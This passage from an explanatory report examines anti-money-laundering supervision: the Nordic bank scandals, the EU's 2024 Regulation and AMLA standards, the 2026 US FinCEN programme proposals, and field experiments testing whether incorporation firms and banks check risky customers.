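That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The follow-up relied on letters and questionnaires from the authorities themselves, plus interviews with some of them, and it mostly counts strategies, plans and manuals, which are easy to produce. In the second round, the reviewers found that one authority had a comprehensive manual with clear advice on adjusting inspections to risk, but used it mainly for training and apparently not for inspecting banks.

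The authorities made slower progress on the follow-up's questions about practice. Almost half still did not make good enough use of their channels to financial intelligence units, tax offices and the police. Many of those lagging behind had been reviewed only recently, so they had little time to improve.

### How suspected banks passed inspection

In Sweden, supervisors and banks could each satisfy their own inspectors without stopping much money laundering. Between 2007 and 2015, suspicious payments passed through the Estonian operations of three Nordic banks. Investigators later estimated the totals at about €200 billion for Denmark's Danske Bank, €135 billion for Sweden's Swedbank and, over a longer period, €25.8 billion for SEB, also Swedish. How much of this money was criminal is unknown. Newspapers and broadcasters exposed the cases between 2017 and 2019.

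In her doctoral thesis at Södertörn University, *Inside the Compliance Puzzle*, Agnes Käll (2025) asks how supervisors could have judged banks such as Swedbank compliant. She was checking customers for Swedbank in Stockholm when its scandal broke. She studied the financial supervisors of Denmark, Estonia and Sweden from 1991 to 2021, using 270 documents and 30 interviews with current and former supervisors and outside experts. Seventeen of the interviews concern Sweden. She placed events on a timeline, coded the material by theme and grouped the themes into three phases. Supervisors first only reacted to new rules, then were put on the defensive by the scandals, and finally took the initiative and worked across borders.

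Käll's explanation builds on legal endogeneity, a theory associated with the American sociologist Lauren Edelman. According to the theory, firms cannot tell what would satisfy a vague legal duty, such as understanding their customers. They therefore create visible measures, like a policy, a training course or a monitoring system, and design them to disturb business as little as possible. Other firms copy these measures, and consultants and lawyers spread them further. In time, inspectors and courts accept them as proof of compliance, so the firms' own procedures come to define what the law requires.

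This can happen without lobbying or deception, so the theory differs from regulatory capture, in which an industry sets out to control its regulator. Käll's example is over-reporting of the kind Takáts modelled, which makes a bank look diligent whether or not it catches more launderers.

Earlier work on the theory mostly treated regulators as passively accepting whatever firms came up with. Käll argues that supervisors help shape what the law means by how they organise inspections. For years the Swedish supervisor had one person working on money laundering, according to several people she interviewed. New directives arrived without new funding, so staff spent their time writing rules and had little left to check whether banks obeyed them. While supervisors treated money laundering as marginal, the large banks strongly influenced what counted as compliance.

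The supervisor also had to satisfy FATF, which reported in 2006 that Sweden complied with only six of its 40 Recommendations. A former official recalled the fear of being blacklisted. Sweden and Denmark improved their laws, and by 2010 FATF saw significant progress in both countries and released them from regular follow-up. The better laws had not stopped suspicious money, which had by then been moving through the Estonian branches and subsidiaries for about three years.

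There is less evidence from inside the banks. In 2013 the Swedish supervisor fined Nordea, another large bank, about €3 million, and in 2015 it imposed the maximum fine of about €5 million for deficiencies that had persisted for years. Its wider review in 2015 found weak customer checks and inadequate systems for spotting suspicious payments at several large banks. These findings could mean that the banks had procedures but did not use them to reduce risk, or that they had not spent enough. Käll interviewed supervisors and outside experts about the banks' conduct, so her account of how supervisors thought is much better supported than any account of why banks designed their controls as they did.

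Part of the explanation is that supervisors checked banks' systems, while the financial intelligence unit and the police decided whether anyone had laundered money. A bank with sound systems could pass honestly and still be used by criminals. The payments in question went through Estonia, while the Swedish inspectors worked mainly on domestic operations. In a 2013 investigation, they did find Swedbank's due diligence in Sweden inadequate.

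Estonia's supervisor, working under the same European directive as other EU supervisors, introduced a new risk-based method in the mid-2010s and inspected Danske Bank's local branch three times. It found that the branch had systematically taken on customers who showed "the simplest and most common suspicious circumstances", and the branch closed its entire business with non-resident customers in 2015. Inspectors could thus find problems that a bank's paperwork hid when they examined the customers themselves. But they acted late, as Russia's central bank had warned them about suspicious accounts in 2006. Danish supervisors, meanwhile, had taken no discernible action on repeated letters from Estonia.

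Malta's transition went wrong because its supervisor, the Financial Intelligence Analysis Unit, did not act on what it found, whereas Sweden's had looked too little. The unit found serious faults at Pilatus Bank in 2016 but closed the case without a penalty, and the EBA concluded in July 2018 that it had breached Union law. Neither rules nor standards for banks could have corrected this failure. Earlier in 2018 Malta had brought the 2015 directive's risk-based duties into force, and the unit supplemented them with detailed procedures that firms were bound to follow. FATF nevertheless placed the country under increased monitoring in June 2021 and lifted the monitoring a year later.

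### What becomes uniform in 2027

The 2024 Regulation removes much of the national variation in what banks must do. Its duties apply from 10 July 2027, according to A&L Goodbody's *AMLA consults on draft RTS on CDD measures and triggers*. Some of these duties are rules like those in FATF's first Recommendations, but more detailed, while others rely on the bank's judgment.

| Subject | Fixed for every bank | Left to depend on risk |
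|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names, date and place of birth, nationalities and usual residence | Verification can wait for up to 60 days if the risk is lower |
| Beneficial owner | Anyone with 25% or more of the company, or with control by other means | The Commission can lower the threshold for riskier kinds of company |
| Updating records | At least every five years, and every year for higher-risk customers | How much sooner to update |
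| Purpose and payments | The bank must understand the account and monitor it | How much information to collect and how closely to watch |

The old directive used a threshold of 25% plus one share, so the change is tiny. The trading company with five shareholders at 20% each would still have no owner who meets the threshold. If the Commission put companies like it in a riskier class, the threshold would normally be 15% or less, and all five shareholders would meet it.

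The new Authority for Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism (AMLA), based in Frankfurt, took over the EBA's functions in this field on 31 December 2025, as Mondaq's *2026 AML/CFT Consultations* reports. From 2028 it is to directly supervise up to 40 high-risk financial firms or groups, chosen from those active in at least six member states. National authorities, overseen by AMLA, will continue to supervise all other firms.

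### The technical standards

The Regulation leaves many details to technical standards, which an agency drafts and the Commission adopts as binding law. The EBA consulted on drafts in March 2025 and published its final versions that October. AMLA then issued its own drafts, three of which it announced on 9 February (AMLA, 2026).

The standard on customer due diligence affects banks most. Unlike FATF's text, it must specify which sources banks may use to verify identity, as Arendt's *Regulation on prevention of use of financial system for ML/TF purposes (AMLR)* explains. It must also list the features that an electronic identity needs for simplified, standard and enhanced checks. A clerk who is unsure whether to accept a letter from the pension office should be able to look up the answer. If the standard omits such letters, a pensioner who relies on one will be worse off than if the bank could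 use its own judgement.

A second standard sets criteria for when a customer has a continuing relationship with a firm and when separate transactions count as linked. These criteria determine whether due diligence is required, for instance when someone splits one large transfer into several small ones. The third covers fines, administrative measures and periodic penalty payments, where the EBA had found differences between countries.

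The EBA's October drafts also included a common method for rating firms' inherent and residual risk and for deciding how often to review the rating, according to Projective Group's *EU Anti-Money Laundering Package Alert*. This method may do more for consistency than any of the rules addressed to banks. Under the 2021 guidelines, each supervisor could choose its own factors and weights, so two supervisors could both follow the guidelines and still rate the same bank differently.

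AMLA had to send its final drafts to the Commission by 10 July 2026. Its February text, *RTS on customer due diligence* (2026), was a consultation draft, so articles could still change or be removed before adoption.

The European Banking Federation (EBF, 2026), the banks' main trade body, wanted more flexibility over birthplaces and multiple nationalities, and no repeat verification of customers whose identity a bank had already properly established. Banks have an obvious interest in cheaper checks, but the point about repeat verification is a good one. If a bank has paid a woman's pension into the same account for twenty years without recording where she was born, asking her now will complete the file but is unlikely to change the bank's assessment of her.

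### How much judgement remains

The Regulation keeps the risk-based approach but limits it. Banks must still assess their customers' risks, and they may still reduce or increase their checks accordingly. But they can no longer decide for themselves which basic facts to collect, and they can no longer leave a low-risk customer's file untouched for ten years.

The Regulation fixes what a bank must ask every account holder and leaves the bank more discretion over purpose, wealth and monitoring. This division broadly fits Kaplow's argument for using rules where situations are common and standards where they are rare.

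Another argument for harmonisation is that a bank active in several countries can use one procedure, and criminals gain less from seeking out countries with lenient laws. Clear duties should also reduce defensive compliance, because a bank that knows exactly what to collect has less reason to collect everything. The Law Society of Ireland's *AMLA seeks views on draft standards* reports that AMLA's chair, Bruna Szego, promised "clear and proportionate rules" that supervisors can enforce consistently. Legal endogeneity is also a reason to prefer clear rules, since firms find it easier to define a law's meaning when the law is vague.

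The case against the more detailed regulation rests on how inspectors behave. Under directives that asked for judgement, many inspectors checked passports and whether documents existed, because those were things they could check. A regulation with longer lists gives them more such things. An inspector can establish in a minute that a birthplace is missing, but needs days to find out whether a company's explanation of its payments is plausible, so a supervisor short of staff will be tempted to look for missing details. Banks will then put their effort into avoiding those findings, even if the law's wording remains risk-based.

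People without the usual papers, such as some pensioners, also find it harder to satisfy uniform lists. The Regulation allows for some of these cases. For example, it accepts a postal address from people who live lawfully in the Union without a fixed home. But it gives no safe harbour to a bank that uses lighter checks on them, so the bank must still expect to defend its decision.

The EBA had already seen the same policy on a smaller scale in its first round of reviews. One authority thought its banks could not yet assess risk, so it had given them more prescriptive instructions until they learned. The EBA accepted the idea in principle, but pointed out that the authority had no plan to relax the instructions later, and that banks that only followed them had little chance to develop their own judgement.

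## The United States: examiners and the 2026 proposals

American banks already work under a mix of requirements much like the one European banks will face in 2027. Fixed rules specify which facts a bank must collect about a new customer, while a looser duty requires it to run a programme suited to its risks. The European Union has made its rules more detailed, but American authorities proposed in 2026 to rely more on banks' judgement and to limit what examiners (a supervisor's inspectors) can punish.

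### Fixed facts in a flexible programme

American AML law is based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress has amended several times. In 1992 Congress let the Treasury set minimum standards for banks' AML programmes. The programmes have four parts, often called pillars: internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress made the programmes compulsory and required banks to identify their customers. The Treasury added customer due diligence, the "fifth pillar", in 2016.

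The identification duties come closest to a fixed list. Before opening an account for an individual, a bank must obtain the person's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, which for most Americans is a Social Security number. When a company applies, the bank must identify everyone who owns at least 25% of it, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. The trading company with nominee directors would again have no owner to declare, and it could name one of those directors as the person in charge. The bank may generally accept the company's answer unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on that answer.

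Banks had hoped to use a federal database of company owners for this work, but in August 2026 the Treasury permanently exempted American companies from reporting to it. *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) describes the loss from the banks' perspective.

The rest of the programme depends on risk. A bank must understand what the customer wants the account for, build a risk profile, watch for suspicious payments and update its records "on a risk basis". It also has some choice in how it verifies identity, so the pensioner without a passport might well get her account if she has an identification number.

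### Two authorities over one bank

The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the American financial intelligence unit, writes the AML rules. It leaves four agencies to examine most banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks; the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC); the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA); and the Federal Reserve. Each agency also has its own programme rule, based on separate banking law, and can punish breaches of it without using FinCEN's powers.

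Examiners decide what satisfies FinCEN's rule without FinCEN present. They need evidence they can check, and a bank that wants a clean report will provide it.

FinCEN's current rule for banks does not explicitly require an annual risk assessment. Yet FinCEN (2026) acknowledges in its April proposal that many institutions produce a single risk assessment document, generally once a year, either by choice or because federal regulators require or expect it. For a bank in the second group, the expectation works much like a rule, except that regulators did not have to publish it for comment first.

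Supervisors can also apply guidance beyond its original purpose. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued advice on managing the risks of the models that banks use. When FinCEN and the agencies asked for comments ten years later, respondents worried that supervisors might expect banks to apply the same advice to their AML controls. FinCEN, which did not help write the advice, shares some of these concerns. It thinks the demands may be too burdensome and poorly suited to combating illicit finance. FinCEN's view does little to reassure banks that are examined by the agencies that issued the advice.

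It is less clear how often examiners contradict one another. In September 2020 FinCEN asked how it could make AML programmes more effective and received 111 comments. Respondents said that banks struggle to set priorities when examiners' expectations are unclear or inconsistent. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has complained of a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation" and of the wide latitude supervisors have. Banks want lighter supervision and Bessent belongs to a government committed to cutting regulation, so neither is neutral. Their complaints also do not show how common the problem is. The European reviewers had better evidence, because they found two supervisors that had reached different conclusions about the same banks.

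### What Congress asked for

Congress accepted part of the criticism when it passed the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill. When the Treasury and the agencies write standards and examine banks, the Act requires them to take into account that more of a bank's attention and resources "should be directed toward higher-risk customers and activities" rather than toward lower-risk ones.

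Any supervisor can endorse closer attention to risky customers, but the words "rather than" are harder to accept because they mean that other customers will get less attention.

The Act also recognises that banks spend private money on work that partly benefits the public. It names serving people with little access to banks as a key policy goal, alongside keeping criminals out. It requires the Treasury to publish national priorities, which banks must build into their programmes, and examiners must assess whether they have done so. FinCEN issued eight priorities in June 2021, including "fraud", but concedes that some describe threats only at a high level, so a bank may not know which threats to look for. The Act requires an update at least every four years, but in April 2026 FinCEN was still citing the 2021 list, while admitting that the government's priorities might have changed.

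### The abandoned proposal of 2024

FinCEN proposed changes to its programme rules in July 2024 to implement the Act, and the four agencies published matching proposals in August. Under FinCEN's proposal, each bank would have had to base its programme on a risk assessment process that considered its own past reports of suspicious activity. The bank's board would have had to approve and oversee the programme.

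Few of the 86 public comments supported the effort. Banks that already assessed their risks feared a new "check-the-box" exercise. Respondents also objected to using past reports as an input because, under the Act, a bank's risk assessment should guide its reports, not the reverse. Their objection was reasonable, since ratings built on past reports tend to be self-confirming, as national risk assessments can be.

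The most important dispute was over FinCEN's clause saying that a bank should focus its resources in a way that "takes into account" higher-risk and lower-risk customers. The clause left out what Congress had accepted, which was that banks would give less attention to lower-risk customers so they could give more to higher-risk ones. An examiner could still have criticised a bank for moving staff away from low-risk accounts, because nothing in the clause clearly allowed it. Respondents urged FinCEN to use the Act's own words, and nobody defended FinCEN's version. FinCEN has since withdrawn the whole proposal.

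### Establishing a programme and maintaining it

FinCEN published the replacement proposal on 10 April 2026, with comments due by 9 June. According to Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs* (2026), FinCEN consulted the four agencies while preparing it so that they could amend their own rules to match. The OCC, the FDIC and the NCUA issued a joint proposal at the same time.

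This time FinCEN copied the Act's wording on higher and lower risks. It also separated a bank's duty to establish a programme from its duty to maintain one. To establish a programme, a bank must design one with all the required parts: risk-based policies and controls, independent testing, a compliance officer based in the United States, and training. The policies must include a documented assessment of the bank's risks, which the bank must update promptly when it knows, or has reason to know, that they have changed significantly. To maintain the programme, the bank must carry it out "in all material respects".

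The bank with three hundred car dealers as customers would have failed to establish a proper programme if its policies ignored the dealers who export for cash. If the policies required a monthly review of those dealers and an analyst skipped a review, that would be a lapse in maintaining the programme.

Under the 2026 proposals, FinCEN, and agencies using its powers, could act against any failure to establish a programme. Once a bank had properly established one, they could take enforcement or significant supervisory action under the programme rule only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. Lapses that were "isolated, technical, or immaterial" would not be enough. Supervisory action would count as significant if supervisors formally identified a fault, told the bank what to correct and called for major or programme-wide remedies. Examiners could still make informal observations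 and suggestions.

The protection covers only actions based on the programme rule, so it would not help a bank that broke a separate duty, such as by failing to report a payment it already suspected. It does not affect criminal liability. The boundary between establishing a programme and maintaining one is also hard to draw. FinCEN lists risk assessment gaps that leave serious risks uncovered as an example of failing to maintain a programme, but sound risk assessment is also part of establishing one. An examiner who wanted to act could describe the same gap as a design fault, to which the protection does not apply.

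For the same reason, the proposal does not offer a true safe harbour. A bank qualifies for the protection by having "reasonably designed" policies, and an examiner decides afterwards whether they were reasonable. FinCEN tries to limit examiners' discretion, arguing that banks know their customers and risks better than the government does and that examiners should not substitute their own subjective judgement for a bank's. Examiners would check that a bank's use of staff follows from its risk assessment, and that the bank deals with any shortage it knows or should know about. A small local bank could rely on its employees' familiarity with customers and would not need an elaborate scoring model.

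FinCEN also hopes to discourage defensive account closures, an aim it links to an August 2025 executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking". A bank that can assess customers one by one has less reason to drop a whole category of them. The proposal should help where banks close accounts because they fear examiners, but not where they close them because the accounts lose money.

### FinCEN's say over bank supervision

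Under the proposal, an agency using FinCEN's delegated powers would have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' written notice before taking significant supervisory action against a bank. It would have to send the relevant evidence, including examiners' working papers, and answer FinCEN's questions. It would then have to consider FinCEN's opinion but would not have to follow it. The agency could shorten the notice period on its own authority to deal with an unsafe practice. FinCEN expected the agencies to impose a similar duty on themselves when they acted under their own laws.

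This could make supervision more consistent, because FinCEN would see draft actions from several agencies and could point out when two of them treated the same fault differently. But it would see only the serious cases. Expectations usually become fixed through examiners' routine comments, which would not reach FinCEN.

FinCEN's director would also consider whether the bank had given investigators highly useful information or had found better ways of detecting crime, for example with artificial intelligence. Considering these factors comes closer to judging results than counting completed forms. A small local bank with few risky customers will have little useful information to report, and FinCEN says it would take that into account.

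### The Federal Reserve's version

The Federal Reserve, which did not join the other agencies in April, published its own proposal on 7 July for the 858 institutions it supervises, according to Orrick's *Fed proposes risk-based BSA/AML program requirements for supervised banks* (2026). In its announcement, the Federal Reserve (2026) said it intended the changes to align with those of the other four authorities. As under the April proposals, banks would direct more attention to higher-risk customers, and supervisors would reserve serious action for significant or systemic failures.

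WilmerHale's *Federal Reserve Follows (To a Degree) FinCEN and Other Banking Agencies* (2026) describes the alignment as partial. The Federal Reserve left out the duty to consult FinCEN. Davis Polk (2026) notes that the board gave no reason for the omission but asked the public whether to include a similar provision. FinCEN's rule would still bind the Federal Reserve when it used powers delegated by FinCEN, but when it acted under banking law, it could proceed without notifying FinCEN. Two banks with the same fault might therefore be treated differently because one has a national charter and the other a state charter.

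King & Spalding's *A New AML/CFT Playbook* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve's proposal as a shift away from a "rules-based, checklist-driven compliance approach". This exaggerates the legal change, because American programmes were already supposed to be risk-based, as respondents said in 2024. The phrase more accurately describes what banks say examiners have turned those programmes into.

### The November proposal on company owners

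In May 2026 the White House issued Executive Order 14406, which called for stronger due diligence and customer identification. It also directed regulators to account for the risks of foreign consular identity cards, especially the matrícula consular that Mexican consulates issue, according to Perkins Coie's *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (2026). The order attributed various financial crime risks to unlawful immigration.

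FinCEN responded on 17 November by proposing three changes to how banks identify the beneficial owners of companies (WilmerHale, *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection*, 2026). One would make permanent a February 2026 order that freed banks from identifying and verifying a company's owners again each time it opens another account. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, called that order "a more efficient, risk-based approach" (Texas Bankers Association, *FinCEN issues exceptive relief on due diligence*, 2026). European banks have asked for similar relief.

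The other two changes carry out the executive order. FinCEN would confirm that banks may ask owners about their immigration status and permission to work, where other risk factors justify it. It would also bar banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. The tax authority issues these taxpayer numbers to people who must file tax returns but cannot get a Social Security number, many of them immigrants.

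The ban is a fixed rule that applies regardless of risk. A bank would have to refuse the number from a woman who has owned the same bakery for fifteen years, even if the bank's staff know her well. The ban would apply only to company owners, so the identification rules for her personal account would not change.

The permission does not oblige banks to do anything, but unwritten requirements can begin this way. According to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026), banks could collect extra information that helps in "mitigating risk or addressing supervisory concerns". A bank that merely suspects its examiner has such concerns has a reason to ask every owner who seems foreign for this information. But WilmerHale warns that Congress, a state or a later administration might demand to know why a bank had asked, and whether it had passed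 the answers to immigration enforcement.

Bessent said the proposal gives banks "more flexibility to effectively combat risk", and the FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, praised it in similar terms in a press release (FDIC, 2026). The relief from repeated checks does give banks more flexibility, as does, in a sense, the permission to ask more, but the ban takes flexibility away.

### What is law so far

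None of the new programme rules was final when Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reviewed them on 26 October, and the November proposal is still open for comment. The changes already in force are much smaller. Since mid-2025, for example, banks have been allowed to get a customer's taxpayer number from a third party instead of the customer.

| Date | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
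|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 | Law |
| July 2024 | FinCEN's first programme proposal | Withdrawn |
| February 2026 | Relief from identifying the same owners at each new account | In force by order |
| April 2026 | Programme proposals from FinCEN, the OCC, the FDIC and the NCUA | Proposed |
| July 2026 | The Federal Reserve's programme proposal | Proposed |
| August 2026 | End of ownership reporting by American companies | Final |
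| November 2026 | Due diligence on company owners | Open for comment until 19 January 2027 |

For now, the 2020 Act supports a bank that wants to move staff towards riskier customers, but the bank has no new programme rule to rely on.

### One missed launderer

A hypothetical bank has 50 analysts, with 30 reviewing alerts on low-risk accounts and 20 on high-risk ones. Each analyst on the high-risk accounts uncovers three launderers a year, and each analyst on the low-risk accounts uncovers one every two years. If the bank moves 20 analysts from the low-risk accounts to the high-risk ones and those rates hold, it will catch 60 more launderers a year among its high-risk customers and 10 fewer among the others. The 20 analysts will probably each find fewer than three a year, because the easiest cases are caught first, but the bank will still catch more launderers overall as long as they find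 more than 10 a year between them.

One of the ten it misses is a retired bookkeeper. Every week she deposits about $9,000 in cash for a drug dealer, less than the amount banks must report automatically. The bank's software raises three alerts, which nobody reads. A year later the police arrest her, and an examiner opens her file.

Under present practice, the examiner sees three unread alerts in the file but no record of the launderers the bank caught because it had moved its staff. The bank can cite the 2020 Act, which examiners must take into account. FinCEN has also said since 2020 that it considers how serious a violation is before punishing it. But the current programme rule does not include the Act's wording on lower-risk customers or define how serious a lapse must be before an agency makes formal demands. The examiner could treat the alerts as a weakness in the bank's monitoring and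 press it to review every low-risk alert since the move. The bank might win the argument, but it may find it cheaper to move the analysts back.

Under the proposal, the bank's exposure would depend on what else she found.

| What the examiner finds | Probable result under the proposal |
|---|---|
| The bank had documented why such accounts were low risk and had staffed them accordingly | An isolated lapse, which could bring informal comment but no significant action |
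| Managers had received reports of thousands of unread alerts and had done nothing | Possibly a significant or systemic failure, open to formal action |
| The bank's own tests had shown that dealers were recruiting pensioners, but it still rated them low risk | A design fault, to which the limit on action does not apply |
| An analyst had read the alerts and suspected the customer, but filed no report | A breach of the separate reporting duty, also outside the limit |

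The cash deposits could undermine the bank's defence even in the first case. FinCEN warns that banks should not automatically dismiss signs of structuring (splitting cash into amounts too small to trigger a report) without asking whether the money might come from drugs or other crime. A procedure that left all such alerts unread might count as a design fault. The bank would be safer if it kept a quick check for structuring and stopped reviewing less informative alerts instead.

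If an agency still wanted formal action and was using FinCEN's powers, FinCEN would have 30 days to bring up the launderers the bank had caught. This window is the proposal's most useful feature for this bank, because nobody in the process currently has to look beyond the bookkeeper's file.

The proposal would therefore reduce the blame a bank could expect for a light check, as a safe harbour does. A bank that left its analysts where they were would also run some risk, because it would have a duty to direct more attention to its riskier customers, and examiners would compare its staffing with its own risk assessment. Examiners seem unlikely ever to criticise a bank for checking pensioners too thoroughly, given how rarely the Dutch central bank's examinations mentioned needless checks.

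### Smarter or weaker supervision?

In October, the industry was still divided over whether the overhaul would bring "smarter or weaker supervision" (Haque, 2026, *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*). Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, cast the only vote against its proposal. In *Statement on the Proposal for Bank Anti-money Laundering Programs*, Barr (2026) objected to a "new, undefined standard" for enforcement and for matters requiring attention, the formal findings that a bank's management must address. He feared that the standard might have unknown effects on the Federal Reserve's ability to ensure that banks comply.

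FinCEN's text supports him on the definition. It defines a significant or systemic failure as a failure to carry out the programme "in all material respects", but "material" is also vague. The examples clarify it a little, and include controls that staff apply inconsistently and monitoring systems that miss large volumes of payments.

The limit could also make it harder to catch problems early, because an examiner usually first sees a systemic failure as a handful of bad files. Suppose she reads 20 files and finds two with serious gaps. By a standard statistical estimate, the bank's true rate of faulty files could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. She would have to read many more files to find out whether the gaps are isolated or widespread, and an agency short of examiners may not pursue the matter. In 2011, British inspectors could tell how common such gaps were only after visiting many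 banks.

FinCEN answers that it does not intend to allow "paper programs" that satisfy the rule on their face but catch nobody. Naming an officer and writing policies would not be enough, because examiners would still test whether the bank carried out the policies. They could act without restriction against a badly designed programme, including one that had fallen behind the bank's risks. Defenders of the proposal can add that the existing system has done little to make banks comply, since nearly all the large American ones have been fined. Examiners would also have more time for serious faults if they spent less on trivial ones.

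This answer is good on design but weaker on early warning. For early warning, FinCEN relies on the informal comments that examiners could still make, and it warns that a bank risks formal action if it fails to address signs of trouble, including those comments. If banks could safely ignore the comments, examiners would lose a way to correct small faults before they grow. But if ignoring them were risky, banks would treat every suggestion as an order, and expectations would become rigid, as they do now.

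The reform's effect also depends on what banks do with the staff it frees. FinCEN expects them to put more people on high-risk customers, but a bank could instead employ fewer analysts. Examiners could object if it had too few to carry out its programme, though the bank would have designed that programme itself.

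## Field experiments on whether banks respond to risk

The American proposals, like FATF's standard, depend on banks treating risky customers differently from safe ones once they are free to do so. Inspectors cannot easily check whether banks do this, because they mostly see the files of accepted customers. To test it, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J. C. Sharman ran two experiments in which they posed as customers of varying risk, sent thousands of emails and compared the replies.

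### Shopping for anonymous companies

The first experiment tested incorporation firms, which register companies for clients and often help them open bank accounts. Many of the companies they sell are shell companies, which have no real business. Most shell companies serve lawful purposes, but if the incorporation firm never recorded who the owner was, the police can trace criminal money only as far as the company.

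Sharman first tried this alone, approaching 54 firms in 2009. He reports in Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* (2016) that buying a company without proving his identity was much easier in the United States and other rich countries than in tax havens. One firm in Wyoming suggested that he also pay to use an employee's Social Security number.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman then repeated the exercise on a much larger scale and published the results in September 2012 as *Global Shell Games*. Through internet searches they found 3,773 incorporation firms in 182 countries, nearly half of them American, and sent them 7,466 emails. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted a company in order to pay less tax, limit their liability and keep their affairs confidential. Each consultant asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the firm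 needed.

The low-risk consultant came from one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. The corruption-risk consultant came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and advised on government procurement, a field notorious for bribes. The consultant who signalled a risk of terrorist financing was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other emails came from the low-risk consultant and added a sentence that mentioned FATF's rules, warned of penalties or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

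The researchers randomly chose which email each firm received. With thousands of firms, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in size, honesty and everything else, so any difference in their answers beyond chance must come from the email. Two people coded each reply separately, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. A reply counted as fully compliant if the firm asked for a notarised or certified copy of an official photo identity document.

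The table gives the results for the international sample, which includes only 63 of the American firms.

| Outcome | Low risk | Corruption risk | Terrorist-financing risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 1,118 | 429 | 425 |
| No reply | 44.9% | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| Refused | 11.1% | 8.4% | 10.1% |
| Offered a company, asked for certified identification | 18.9% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| Offered a company, asked for weaker identification | 16.5% | 14.0% | 11.1% |
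| Offered a company, asked for no identification | 8.7% | 8.9% | 5.4% |

Findley and colleagues concluded that the firms were "remarkably insensitive" to obvious corruption risks, and even less likely to demand certified documents from the corruption-risk consultant than from the low-risk one. The second finding is weaker than it sounds, because fewer firms answered the corruption-risk consultant at all. Among firms that offered a company, 43% asked the low-risk consultant for certified documents, compared with 40% for the corruption-risk consultant and 48% for the one who signalled terrorist financing. These groups are no longer strictly randomized, since each firm chose whether to answer, but the figures suggest that firms hardly changed their checks.

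The firms' willingness to deal changed more. They offered the low-risk consultant a company in 44% of cases, the corruption-risk consultant in 38%, and the one who signalled terrorist financing in 32%. They avoided risky customers mainly by not replying.

The researchers doubted that silence had much to do with risk. They sent every firm that had never replied a harmless enquiry that asked little more than whether it was still in business, and more than 90% ignored that too. Firms that habitually ignore such emails therefore explain most of the silence. But random assignment spread those firms evenly between the terrorist-financing and low-risk profiles, and 13 percentage points more firms ignored the terrorist-financing profile, so some firms must have read the email and decided not to answer.

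### Rules, bribes and tax havens

Telling firms about FATF's rules did not make them more likely to follow them. Offering extra money for confidentiality cut the proportion asking for certified documents from 18.9% to 14.2%. Internationally, warnings of penalties did not improve compliance, and *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2013), based on 1,264 of the firms, found that they made firms less likely to reply and less likely to comply. In the United States, however, mentioning the tax authority reduced the share of firms offering a company without requiring any identification from 11.1% to 7.6%. American firms may have taken their own tax authority more seriously than FATF, an intergovernmental body in Paris.

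The largest differences were between countries. On average, a customer would have to approach about 25 firms in tax havens before one offered a company without requiring identification, but only 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. Of the 1,722 firms in the separate American sample, just 10 asked for certified documents. In *Anonymous shell companies* (2017), a later article based on 1,639 firms, Allred, Findley and colleagues report that 40% of tax-haven firms asked the low-risk consultant for certified documents, against 14% in rich countries. Tax havens earn a lot from incorporation and have little power to resist an international blacklist, so their governments have good reason to watch these firms.

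Firms were not randomly assigned to countries, so this comparison cannot prove that supervision made the difference. But several countries that license and inspect incorporation firms had almost perfect records, while many American states did neither. In *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a summary of the experiment, Zimmerman also concludes that regulation and auditing matter more than knowledge of international law. British banks likewise met their duties better when they expected an inspection.

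### Real companies and five thousand banks

Incorporation firms are often tiny and unregulated, whereas banks have compliance departments and much to lose. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore sent similar requests to banks. They published it as "Banking Bad?" in the *American Journal of Political Science* and described the design more fully in a conference draft, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021).

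Lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, so this time the researchers used truthful emails. They set up a dozen real companies, owned by one of the three researchers, and had research assistants write to banks under the assistants' own names. The companies offered consultancy on subjects the owner worked on, and the revenue mentioned in the emails came from his research grants. The emails left out only that the enquiry was part of a study. In March 2018 the researchers also told FinCEN their plans.

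The banks came from the membership list of SWIFT, the network that carries messages about international payments. The sample of roughly 5,000 included every head office on the list and a random selection of branches. Each received three emails from different companies, at least three months apart, for a total of 15,563. About 7,000 incorporation firms received similar requests.

FATF tells banks to consider where a customer comes from, so the main signal of risk was the company's country of registration.

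| Place of registration | Intended signal |
|---|---|
| Australia, New Zealand | Low risk, used as the baseline |
| United Kingdom | Low risk, as a possible second baseline |
| Delaware, California | A country that pursues foreign banks for breaking its laws |
| British Virgin Islands, Seychelles | Tax evasion |
| Papua New Guinea, Bangladesh | Corruption |
| Pakistan | Terrorist financing |

Half the emails contained only the basic request. The others added one or more of five statements, in any combination. Four concerned the rules, saying that international standards required banks to identify the owner, that the company wanted to keep a good reputation, that breaches could bring penalties, and that the local central bank enforced the requirement. The fifth, which should have alarmed any bank wherever the company came from, said that the owner would not reveal his identity because secrecy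 was so important to him.

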